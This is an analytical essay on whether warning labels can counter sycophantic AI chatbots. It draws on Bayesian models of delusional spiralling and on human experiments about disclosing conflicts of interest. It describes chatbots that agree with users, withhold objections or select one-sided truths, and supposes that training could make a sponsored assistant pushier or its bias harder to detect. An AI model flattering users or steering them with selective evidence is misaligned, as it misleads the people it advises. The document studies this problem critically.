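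Even a perfect warning cannot replace the objections that a sycophant withholds. Of the 400 users who are wrong, the candid adviser contradicts 280 and the sycophant contradicts 112. So 168 users miss an objection that the candid adviser would have raised, and a notice about the system's habits cannot tell them that they are among the 168. If all users choose whichever view now seems more likely, 820 choose correctly after talking to the candid adviser and 652 after talking to the sycophant. The warning doesn't change the 652, because it lowers users' confidence from 82 to 65 per cent, which is still above half.

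A warning makes a difference when acting on a mistaken belief would be harmful. Suppose a user should confront an employer only if they are at least 75 per cent sure of their case. Without a warning, all 828 users who heard agreement would go ahead, including 288 who are wrong. A perfect warning would stop all of them from going ahead on the chatbot's word alone.

### Two models of users and sycophantic chatbots

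Two formal analyses published in 2026 extend this reasoning to longer conversations. Both assume a user who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability given new evidence, so wishful thinking can't be the reason if the user goes wrong.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths model a user trying to discover how something works. The user starts with some data, settles on a hypothesis and shares it with the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would reply with examples drawn from the real process, and enough of them would lead the user to the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses the user was considering. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the user's hypothesis instead. The user doesn't know this and treats each example as independent evidence.

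Batista and Griffiths prove that such users, on average, make no progress toward the truth. If *h* is a hypothesis, *d*₀ the original data and *d*₁ the chatbot's example, the average value of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) equals p(*h* | *d*₀), the probability the user began with. This is because the chatbot supplies examples at the rates that users' existing beliefs predict. But an individual who keeps receiving examples based on one hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

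Their experiment with hidden number rules tested this. All participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had three rounds to find the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Of those who gave a final answer, 5.9 per cent found the rule with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Among people who received random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it. The random sequences also reduced participants' confidence by 57 points on a 100-point scale, while the ordinary chatbot slightly raised it. With a chatbot instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary one, so the low success rate seems to have more to do with the choice of examples than with flattery.

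Batista and Griffiths did not model a user who knows about the bias, but their assumptions imply how such a user would respond. If the chatbot builds its example to fit the user's hypothesis, the example is equally likely to appear whether or not the hypothesis is true. An informed user would therefore learn nothing from it and would become no more confident in the hypothesis.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, do model informed users. They wanted to explain cases in which people became dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. In their simulations, a user starts out undecided about a yes/no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round:

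- The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as their current belief in it warrants.
- The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
- An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated, even if the claim is false.
- The user updates their belief.

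Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, running 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted a catastrophic spiral whenever the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. A naive user, who assumes that every reply is impartial, reaches that level of certainty after only 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common when 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half of conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common but did not eliminate them, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention.

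Informed users did far better. They knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to estimate from the conversation how often it was being sycophantic. Spirals occurred in at most about 1 per cent of their conversations. When 10 to 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. It fell when sycophancy was more frequent, because users could detect it easily. A sycophantic chatbot that said only true things misled informed users more often than one that made things up, probably because selective truths leave fewer signs of bias.

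Any reasoning from noisy evidence carries some of this remaining risk. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and correctly understands how the replies arise will reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one case in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought possible. In these models, knowing about sycophancy protects users from most false certainty, but it isn't enough for them to learn the truth. When most replies were sycophantic, informed users learned to distrust the chatbot and stayed close to 50 per cent.

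Chandra and colleagues treat their informed user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, and a warning label would leave users knowing much less than that user does. They also mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

### What the models leave out

In both models, every reply counts as fresh evidence. In the illustrative example, an unwarned user who asked the sycophant three times and counted each agreement separately would reach 98 per cent confidence. If the second and third replies only repeated the first, the justified figure would still be 65 per cent. Real chatbots seem to build on what they have already written. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional conversations and found that the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its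 later ones did the most to sustain the delusions. Models with independent replies may therefore understate the danger to naive users, at least in conversations that are already delusional.

Repeated interactions could also help users notice the pattern. Batista and Griffiths remark that a chatbot is likely to agree with someone who suggests that films are getting longer, and also with someone who suggests that they are getting shorter. A user who tried both would have good evidence of sycophancy, but people seldom argue against themselves to test an adviser. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study suggesting that many rounds of feedback can teach recipients how to respond to disclosure, but they doubt that this is practical where bias is hard to identify. Encouragingly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot's moderating effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly,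 although their experiment did not establish that experience was the reason.

That experiment also casts doubt on how the models represent sycophancy. In both models, a sycophantic reply only supports the user, but Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot also raised opposing considerations. The models fit a chatbot that withholds objections better than one that plays them down.

Neither model lets the user ask anyone else. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) makes the same point about economic models of persuasion, which usually treat the sender as the receiver's only source, although real receivers often have others. In the example, a user is 65 per cent sure after the sycophant agrees. If the user then asks a friend who is as candid as the candid adviser, and the friend disagrees, the user's confidence should fall to 21 per cent. The friend supplies the objection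 that the chatbot left out, so a warning could do more good by sending people to a second adviser than by making them discount the first.

People may not use the second opinion well. Loewenstein and colleagues review an experiment that paired conflicted advice with unconflicted advice, and report that recipients weighed the two properly only under nearly perfect conditions. Recipients had to know which advice was biased, the bias had to be clear, and both pieces of advice had to arrive at the same time. A user who turns from one chatbot to another is unlikely to meet those conditions, since developers may have trained both on similar ratings and the second may also agree with the user.

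## How disclosure changes the adviser: laboratory experiments on moral licensing

A client who knows an adviser's bias can correct for it only if disclosure doesn't make the adviser exaggerate more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how advisers respond to disclosure in an experiment published in 2005, and most later researchers on the question have built on or disputed its findings.

### Six jars of coins

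According to Cain's dissertation, the researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly assigned each one to be an adviser or a recipient. The task was to estimate the value of six jars of coins, which held from $10.01 to $27.06, with an average of $18.16. Advisers knew that each jar held between $10 and $30, examined it closely, and wrote down a suggested value. Recipients read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and made their own estimate. Recipients earned $5 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse one, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.

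The researchers paid advisers in one of three ways:

- With **aligned pay**, advisers earned more when the recipient was accurate, and a note told the recipient so.
- With a **hidden conflict**, advisers earned more the further the recipient overestimated, up to $5.50, and the recipient did not know.
- With a **disclosed conflict**, the pay was the same, but a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the recipient about it.

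Advisers also privately recorded their best estimate and could earn up to $2 for its accuracy. The difference between this estimate and their advice measures how much they exaggerated. The last column of the table gives the p-value for the comparison between a hidden and a disclosed conflict. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if disclosure had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

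| Average per jar | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict | p-value, hidden v. disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 | 0.71 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 | below 0.05 |
| Exaggeration | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 | below 0.05 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 | 0.19 |
| Gap between advice and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 | 0.11 |
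| Recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 | below 0.01 |
| Recipient's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 | 0.052 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 | 0.07 |

Disclosure more than doubled how much advisers exaggerated, while their private estimates hardly changed. Recipients who knew about the conflict seem to have discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but this difference was not significant and did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration. Recipients' errors grew significantly. They also earned less and advisers earned more, but both differences narrowly missed significance.

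The average estimate under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Recipients still did worse because their individual errors reduced their earnings, even though overestimates and underestimates canceled out in the average. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. This may be why recipients were no less accurate when the adviser had a hidden conflict than when the adviser's pay was aligned with their interests.

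To correct for the undervaluing, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each jar had held the amount that advisers with aligned pay privately estimated. The recipients' average error was then $3.41 with aligned pay, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one, and both differences in earnings became significant. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the evidence on earnings depend partly on hypothetical jar values. Each group also had only 21 to 24 advisers, and the researchers excluded two extreme suggestions from one adviser, of one cent and $4,000.

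Another experiment by Cain and Moore may help to explain why recipients corrected so little. They asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to raise their answer, some that it came from someone trying to lower it, and some that it was random. A fourth group read a vague warning, modelled on those common in industry, that the source might have been trying to influence them. The figures strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

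### House prices and a replication

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's next project, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), used a task that people could judge better. The main study had 261 participants, and recipients estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers, but not recipients, knew the houses' tax valuations and the prices of similar homes nearby. Each recipient kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers with a conflict to disclose had to copy out the disclosure by hand.

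With aligned pay, the average advice was about $204,000, whether or not the recipient knew how the adviser was paid. The average rose to $236,137 when the adviser had a hidden conflict and to $255,394 when the conflict was disclosed. Advisers in both conflict groups privately valued the houses at about $203,000 to $204,000, so they did not believe the higher figures they gave. Disclosure increased their average exaggeration from $31,351 to $51,562.

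Recipients discounted significantly more this time, by about $25,600 compared with $11,200, and this moved their estimates towards the true price, but not far enough. Their average estimate was about $8,400 higher with disclosure, though not significantly, and their earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. Advisers' earnings rose from $2.67 to $2.98, but not significantly.

In both experiments, participants learned the true values in the later rounds, but this did not noticeably help recipients. Recipients might have improved with more than these few rounds of feedback, but Cain points out that home buyers get even less, because they rarely find out what the houses they turned down sold for. Cain also warns against concluding that disclosure is generally counterproductive, and expects it to help experienced clients such as institutional investors, who may know how much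 to discount the advice.

Sunita Sah published a direct replication of the house-price study in 2019, with slight changes for recipients. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose the conflict. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure led recipients to give higher estimates, become less accurate or discount the advice more. In the combined data from both studies, however, recipients were financially worse off with disclosure. The effect on advisers is therefore better supported than the harm to recipients, which is clear only in some measures.

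### Two reasons to exaggerate more

The researchers proposed two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the recipient has been warned. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest may limit their bias out of fairness to the recipient, and disclosure can make more bias seem fair. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice to offset the discounting they expect from the recipient.

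An adviser can exaggerate strategically in the coin-jar game without any change of conscience. In an invented case, an adviser who believes that a jar holds $17 needs the recipient to estimate just over $22 to earn the maximum. The best suggestion is a little over $24 if the adviser expects an unwarned recipient to subtract $2 from the advice, and a little over $28 if the adviser expects a warned recipient to subtract $6.

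Moral licensing and strategic exaggeration may need different remedies. Reminding advisers of their duty to the client might counter licensing, but it would have less effect on strategic exaggeration, which depends on how advisers expect the client to respond.

Cain and colleagues tested each explanation in a follow-up study, and Loewenstein and colleagues summarise the results. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected recipients to dismiss obvious exaggeration.

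The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged biased advice meant to mislead someone as less unethical if a disclosure came first. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes one of these studies, in which advisers rated the ethics of deliberately suggesting a number of jelly beans outside the range that contained the true number. These judgements support the idea that people see a warning as permission, but they do not establish that such judgements caused the exaggeration in the other experiments.

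Another experiment, reported in *Disclosing advisor’s interests neither helps nor hurts*, found neither effect. The researchers measured how advisers expected recipients to react, to separate strategic from moral motives. Advisers did not expect recipients to react drastically to disclosure, and they did not consider deception more acceptable after it. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure.

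Psychologists also use "moral licensing" for a broader effect, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Many online studies of that effect have failed to replicate, so the broader effect offers limited support for the narrower claim about disclosure.

### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

Advisers in the coin-jar and house-price studies could not choose how the researchers paid them. Many real advisers have some choice. A doctor, for example, can decline a drug company's gifts. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether having this choice changes the effect of disclosure.

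Their first experiment, with 97 pairs of people, gave advisers no choice. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 were filled. Recipients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if their estimate was within 10 of the correct number. Advisers earned $5 if the recipient guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high. Disclosure backfired again, with the average advice 92 dots too high when recipients knew about the adviser's pay and 29 too high when they didn't. Recipients' estimates were 100 dots too high with disclosure and 14 too high without it.

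In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to be paid $5 if the recipient's estimate was accurate or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option, which created a conflict of interest, was chosen by 63 per cent of advisers when recipients would not learn of the choice and 33 per cent when they would. Advice was on average 8 dots too high with disclosure, compared with 62 without it. With disclosure, the share of recipients who came within 10 dots of the truth rose from 14 to 35 per cent, and their average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

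The improvement came mainly from advisers who refused the conflict of interest. Disclosure did not significantly change the advice of those who accepted it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to feel licensed by a disclosure when they chose the conflict themselves. Advisers who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. About three-quarters of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

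In a third experiment, 248 university alumni acted as advisers. When nobody would disclose the conflict, 39 per cent accepted it, compared with 16 per cent when disclosure was compulsory. In a group that could choose whether to disclose, 23 per cent accepted it, which was not significantly different from the rate under compulsory disclosure. But recipients in this group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Voluntary disclosure might have had less effect if recipients could have overlooked an adviser's silence.

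### Norms, penalties and reputations

Advisers also behave differently depending on what they think their role requires. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure draws attention to the norms of the setting, which may put either the client or the adviser first. Disclosure tended to increase bias among research participants playing financial advisers and reduce it among those playing medical advisers. It typically reduced bias among real financial and medical professionals, whose norms often emphasise the client. If this is right, the coin-jar result may have occurred partly because students in a guessing game had no professional duty to remember.

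Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed the basic design by letting recipients decline to act on the advice and letting some of them punish a bad adviser. The researchers divided 202 students into investors and advisers. Investors received 100 points, worth $10, and chose how many to put into a risky asset. They doubled that stake if they predicted the asset's value to within 10, and lost half of it otherwise. Investors knew only that the value lay between 1 and 100, while advisers knew that it lay between 26 and 50. If the investor bought any of the asset, the adviser received a bonus of 40 per cent of the investor's prediction.

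In half the groups, an investor could give up 10 points to have the adviser fined 25 points if the advice was wrong by more than 10. The fine was just large enough to cancel what the adviser could gain by persuading an investor to go from 38, the honest suggestion, to 100.

| Group | Bias in advice | Investor's error | Investor's earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no penalty | 20 | 22 | 93 |
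| No disclosure, penalty available | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure, no penalty | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure, penalty available | 10 | 14 | 134 |

When the conflict was disclosed and investors could impose a penalty, advice was significantly less biased and predictions were significantly more accurate than in the other three groups. Disclosure alone had no significant effect on bias, so it did not backfire, perhaps because advisers had to look trustworthy to earn any bonus. With disclosure but no penalty, 22 per cent of investors bought none of the asset, whereas all of them bought some when there was neither. Only 15 per cent of investors who knew about the conflict used the penalty, so the threat of it seems to have been enough to reduce bias.

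Experience may help too. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, first replicated the coin-jar finding that disclosure can make advice more biased. The effect then shrank or even reversed as advisers gained experience and could build reputations. But they also found that not disclosing conflicts could help reputations form.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 72 people played 29 rounds in groups of two advisers and two recipients. Each adviser estimated the value of two jars of coins, A and B. In most rounds, recipients chose an adviser after seeing star ratings from earlier recipients, then picked a jar and received its value if that round counted for payment. Advisers earned 75 cents each time a recipient chose them and another 50 cents if the recipient picked jar A. An extra star raised an adviser's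 chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

Without disclosure, reputation seems to have been enough to keep advisers honest. They valued the same jar about equally whether it was jar A or jar B. When recipients knew about the bonus, advisers valued a jar 52 cents more if it was jar A. This bias was small for jars worth nearly $18, and only marginally significant in Deck and Tracy's most cautious analysis. Recipients also could not easily detect it, because they learned the rejected jar's value only to within $2. Yet for any given pair of valuations, recipients were about 10 percentage points more likely to pick jar A when they knew that it paid the adviser.

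Cain and Banker argue that these results differ because disclosure works best in experiments where recipients or the rules can identify a lie. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a very narrow range for the true value, so feedback often exposed those who had gone outside it. Under Church and Kuang's rules, every bad adviser paid a fine if their investor had asked for a penalty and lost money. According to Cain and Banker, the medical advisers in some of Sah's experiments knew which option was better, while the financial advisers could plausibly claim to believe their own advice. Deniability, rather than professional norms, might therefore explain the difference between the two groups. Cain and Banker accept that Sah's better-controlled experiments suggest that medical norms can reduce deliberate lying after disclosure, but say that real conflicts more often produce bias that advisers do not notice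 in themselves.

Cain was defending his own earlier work, but his argument also fits Deck and Tracy's later result, in which advisers skewed their valuations by an amount that recipients could hardly detect. In Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, however, advisers knew the exact number of dots, so every inflated figure was a deliberate falsehood, and disclosure still made them exaggerate more. The recipients had no way to check the figures, so the risk of getting caught may restrain advisers more than knowing that they have lied.

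### When the adviser is a machine

The advisers in these experiments were all people. With a chatbot, licensing might affect the model, whose replies could change when its instructions mention that users have received a warning. It might also affect the people who run the company, who could feel freer to build a biased product.

A human adviser who has copied out a disclosure by hand is almost certainly aware of it, but a notice can directly affect a chatbot's replies only if it is in the text that the model processes. A banner above the chat window is normally just part of the web page, so it has no direct effect unless the operator also puts the warning into the model's instructions or the conversation. If the operator has the chatbot deliver the notice in its first message, the notice becomes part of the conversation, and later replies may depend on it.

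The direction of any such effect is hard to predict. Language models learn from human writing, which includes examples of people who treat a disclaimer as permission and of professionals who treat it as a reminder of their duty. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested showed little sign of strategic exaggeration, but they were not advising people who had read a warning.

Training could produce something like strategic exaggeration even if the model has no strategy. Suppose a company trains its assistant to increase sales of a sponsor's product, using conversations with users who have read a notice about the sponsor. If those users discount mild recommendations, the replies that still lead to sales will tend to be pushier, and training will make such replies more common. The same could happen with sycophancy. If warned users gave low ratings to obvious flattery but not to one-sided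 facts, training would replace the flattery with a bias that is harder to notice. If they could recognise both, their ratings would help remove the problem.

The company is the closer parallel to the human advisers. Its staff decide how strongly an assistant should promote a product, or how much agreement to tolerate. Like participants in the 2011 study, they could reason that misleading people is less wrong after a warning. They also make these decisions as a group. In research that Cain reviews, groups cooperated less with each other than individuals did, and made less generous offers when dividing money. Cain infers that advisers who see themselves as a group apart from their clients may give more self-interested advice. This is an extrapolation, because that research did not test disclosure.

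A notice can also help an adviser deflect complaints. Cain quotes the brokerage Charles Schwab's disclosure that the firm, its staff, its consultants or their clients may hold positions in the companies its research mentions. The disclosure covers almost every possibility and gives the reader no information about any particular recommendation. A warning that a chatbot "may agree" with users who are wrong is just as general. A company could cite it after almost any bad advice, whether or not a court would accept it as a defence.

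Companies may respond to a disclosure rule by finding ways around it instead of avoiding the conflict of interest. Cain found that advisers may try to avoid meeting the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even at some loss to themselves. Under New York's notice rule, an operator could drop one of the three features that define an AI companion, such as unprompted questions about emotions, and continue to give agreeable personal advice without the notice.

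Sah and Loewenstein's results suggest that a notice is more likely to improve advice if a company can avoid it only by giving up the conflict of interest. A compulsory notice about sponsored recommendations would meet this condition, but an identity disclosure would not. Whether a sycophancy warning would meet it depends on how legislators write the rule. If every chatbot had to carry the same warning, a developer that greatly reduced sycophancy would still have to show it. If the rule applied only to chatbots above a measured rate of sycophancy, developers could avoid the warning by reducing sycophancy below that rate.

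Bias is easier to measure in chatbots than in people. Cain and Banker worry most about unintended bias that nobody can prove, and sycophancy learned from ratings fits that description in any single conversation. But a regulator can give a model the same dispute from each party's side, thousands of times, and count how often the model supports whoever is asking. A regulator can't test a doctor this way, because the doctor would remember the patient's first visit. These tests would make a pattern of bias much harder to deny, and combined with penalties, they could recreate some of the conditions in which Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked.

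Researchers could test for licensing in AI models in a similar way. They could give a model a reason to favor a sponsor, ask it the same questions with and without telling it that users know about the sponsor, and compare its recommendations. To test for licensing in companies, they could ask developers to write instructions for a sponsored assistant, tell half of them that users will see a notice, and measure how hard each assistant pushes the sponsor's product.

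## How disclosure changes the recipient: trust, pressure and insinuation anxiety

Disclosure can harm recipients even if it doesn't change the advice. A client who learns about an adviser's commission may trust the recommendation less but still follow it, because refusing has become more awkward.

### Choosing the worse die

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, report six experiments on this problem. For the first, they recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, the chooser, who would roll one of two dice for a prize. The best prize was a $20 Amazon voucher on die A and a $5 voucher on die B. In a pilot test without advisers, 98 per cent of people preferred die A. The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form that listed every prize, handed it to the chooser and watched the chooser circle A or B.

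Some advisers earned a roll of their own whatever the chooser did. Of these, 93 per cent recommended die A, and 93 per cent of their choosers took it. The other advisers earned a roll only if the chooser picked die B, and most of them recommended it. Some of this second group had to copy out a disclosure that ended, "so it is in my interest that you choose die B."

The share of choosers who took die B on an adviser's recommendation rose from 53 per cent to 81 per cent when advisers disclosed their incentive, although the form in front of the choosers showed that die A had better prizes. Choosers were also less pleased with their choice after disclosure. On a five-point scale, their belief that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86, and their discomfort about turning the adviser down rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

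These figures leave out choosers whose advisers recommended die A despite the incentive. When they are included, disclosure still raised the share who took die B, from 42 to 76 per cent. Disclosure did not significantly change how many advisers recommended die B, so most of the increase must have come from a change in the choosers' behaviour.

The prizes in this experiment were small. In the second experiment, with 124 people, most of them students, the top prize on die A was a $50 voucher. Die A's prizes were worth about $30 more in total than die B's, so choosing die B cost about $5 on average. Disclosure raised compliance with the bad advice from 36 to 82 per cent. In the sixth experiment, each die had a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about, so choosers had some reason to think the advice might be good. Disclosure raised compliance from 64 to 87 per cent.

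Even $5 is trivial compared with what people can lose on a mortgage or a course of treatment. Sah and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that real advisers also have more to gain from applying pressure, and that it would be unethical to push people into costly mistakes for an experiment.

### Seeming unhelpful and seeming distrustful

The researchers attribute the extra compliance to a **panhandler effect**, in which people feel pressure to follow advice because the adviser's disclosure sounds like a request for a favour. A chooser may hear "I gain if you pick die B" as "please pick die B". The name comes from an American word for a beggar, since someone who would cross the street to avoid a beggar might still give money when asked directly.

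Ordinary generosity is a less likely explanation. Choosers who learned of the adviser's incentive did not like the adviser more or think the adviser more honest. In later experiments, they were also much less likely to help when the adviser could not see their choice, even though helping would have benefited the adviser just as much.

**Insinuation anxiety** is a recipient's worry that refusing advice will imply that the adviser is biased or corrupt. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial to a patient who would rather stay on an existing drug. If the patient refuses, the doctor may assume the patient dislikes risk. But if the doctor has just disclosed a referral fee, the refusal can look like an accusation. The accusation seems serious because people tend to blame biased advice on deliberate corruption.

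People feel the panhandler effect when they do not want to seem unhelpful, and insinuation anxiety when they do not want to seem distrustful. Customers of a used-car dealer have little reason for insinuation anxiety, because the dealer already expects them to be suspicious, but they might still feel sorry for a dealer who needs one more sale to keep the job. Patients may feel no duty to increase a doctor's income, but they may dread suggesting that the doctor is a crook.

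### Three imagined doctors and a real ferry

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain later ran four experiments on insinuation anxiety. In the first three, participants imagined they were patients and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending one of two options.

- In the first, with 112 people, the doctor recommended a clinical trial and, in the disclosure group, mentioned a referral fee from the drug's manufacturer.
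- In the second, with 785 people, the doctor recommended either an early colonoscopy or minor surgery at a distant centre, and stood to earn more from both.
- In the third, with 485 university alumni, the doctor needed patients for a study that would help his career.

The table gives average ratings on five-point scales, first without disclosure and then with disclosure by the doctor. For the third experiment, it uses the version in which the doctor had the most to gain.

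| Doctor's interest | Trust | Insinuation anxiety | Likelihood of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral fee | 4.02 → 3.68 | 2.41 → 3.13 | 3.48 → 3.30 |
| Payment for treatment | 3.91 → 3.41 | 2.28 → 2.73 | 3.73 → 3.14 |
| Research career | 3.63 → 3.17 | 1.98 → 2.37 | 3.01 → 2.51 |

In all three experiments, disclosure reduced trust and increased insinuation anxiety, but it did not increase compliance. It made no significant difference to compliance in the first experiment, and it made people less willing to follow the advice in the other two. Anxiety stayed near or below the middle of the scale.

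Participants reacted in much the same way whether the doctor seemed to volunteer the information or the law required it. In the third experiment, the size of the doctor's interest made no significant difference either. A doctor who said he had nothing to gain received more trust and caused less anxiety than one who didn't mention the subject, but participants were no more likely to take his advice.

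The researchers suspected that people underestimate how uncomfortable a real refusal would be, so they ran the fourth experiment face to face. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a middle-aged man in business clothes offered 253 passengers $5 to complete a short survey. They could then keep the $5 or enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, and $4.72 on average. The man received 50 cents each time someone chose the lottery.

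Without any advice, 8 per cent of passengers chose the lottery. When the man recommended it and said that it often paid well, 20 per cent did. When he disclosed before recommending it that he would get a small bonus, 42 per cent did, although passengers trusted him less. In a fourth group, he said before recommending the lottery that it carried some risk, and 17 per cent chose it. The longer conversation alone therefore does not explain the increase after disclosure.

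It is less clear whether insinuation anxiety caused the increase. Passengers who heard about the bonus reported only slightly more of this anxiety, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). They did not report feeling significantly more pressure to help the man. The lottery cost passengers only 28 cents on average, so some may simply have been willing to do him a small favour.

The effect also appeared only among women. When the man disclosed his bonus, 47 per cent of women took the lottery he recommended, compared with 15 per cent when he did not mention the bonus. Among men, the figures were 29 and 32 per cent. The researchers had not predicted this difference between men and women, and both groups were small. The same man advised everyone, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a different adviser.

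### When recipients discount too little

Social pressure aside, many people follow advice after a warning because they do not discount it enough. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who received a single piece of conflicted advice took it nearly at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed.

Some recipients worry little about conflicts of interest. In one survey that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, more than 90 per cent of patients had little or no concern about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Sah and colleagues cite evidence that many patients accept that conflicts can affect doctors in general, but few can imagine them affecting their own doctor.

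Disclosure can even increase trust. A patient who learns that a drug company pays their doctor may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or assume that the company would pay only a leading specialist. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) studied disclosure that involves no payment in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*. Surgeons are more likely than other doctors to recommend surgery, and some tell their patients so.

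The researchers used recorded conversations between surgeons and men with prostate cancer that had not spread. The men could choose surgery or radiation, which had similar survival rates. University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias Patients Are More Likely Trust Them* (2016) reports that there were 219 men, treated at four hospitals for military veterans. Surgeons acknowledged a bias towards surgery to 35 of them, and 25 of those men (71 per cent) had surgery. Of the other 184 men, 47 (about 26 per cent) had surgery.

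The surgeons were not assigned to disclose, so the difference may have other causes. The two groups of men had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery before the consultations, which makes it less likely that surgeons disclosed mainly to men who already wanted an operation. But Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel found that surgeons who disclosed their bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so their patients may have responded to the stronger recommendation.

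A randomised experiment avoided this problem. About 450 men watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon and imagined that they were the patient. Of those who heard him admit a bias towards surgery, 74 per cent chose it, compared with 65 per cent of those who did not. The admission also increased their trust in his expertise. However, when he admitted the bias, he also said that he knew more about surgery than about radiation, so the experiment could not separate the effect of admitting a bias from that of claiming expertise.

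These surgeons are the nearest human parallel to a chatbot that admits it tends to agree with users. Both disclose a habit of judgement rather than a payment, and both may seem candid for doing so. But a surgeon's bias comes partly from experience, which is a good reason to listen to their advice about surgery, while a tendency to agree is no evidence of knowledge. If the parallel holds, a chatbot's admission might make it seem more honest, but should do less than a surgeon's to make it seem expert.

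Sah, Malaviya and Thompson found a similar effect with an online advertisement. They showed young adults a real blog post that praised a website for finding flats. A notice in large bold type saying the website had paid for the post made readers more inclined to follow the blogger's advice and to consider her an expert. Fewer than half of those who saw the notice remembered what it disclosed. In another experiment, the researchers asked some readers to write down their thoughts about the notice. This made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as it was without a notice. A prominent notice may therefore do little good unless readers stop to think about it.

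### When recipients discount too much

Recipients can also overreact to a disclosure. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose any payment they received from the lender. Lenders pay brokers extra for arranging a loan at a higher interest rate. A broker can keep this money or use it to reduce the borrower's upfront costs, so a loan that earns the broker a payment can still be the cheaper one.

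Two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tested the proposal in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (Lacko and Pappalardo, 2004). They showed the costs of two hypothetical loans to about 500 people who had recently taken out a mortgage. Some participants also saw one of three versions of a disclosure about a payment to the broker on one of the loans. In one test the loan with the payment was cheaper, and in the other both loans cost the same. The table gives the range of results across the groups.

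| Response | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cheaper loan | about 90% | 63–72% |
| Would choose the cheaper loan | 85–94% | 60–70% |
| Would choose the more expensive loan | 0–3% | 16–27% |
| Recognised that two loans cost the same | 95–99% | 49–57% |
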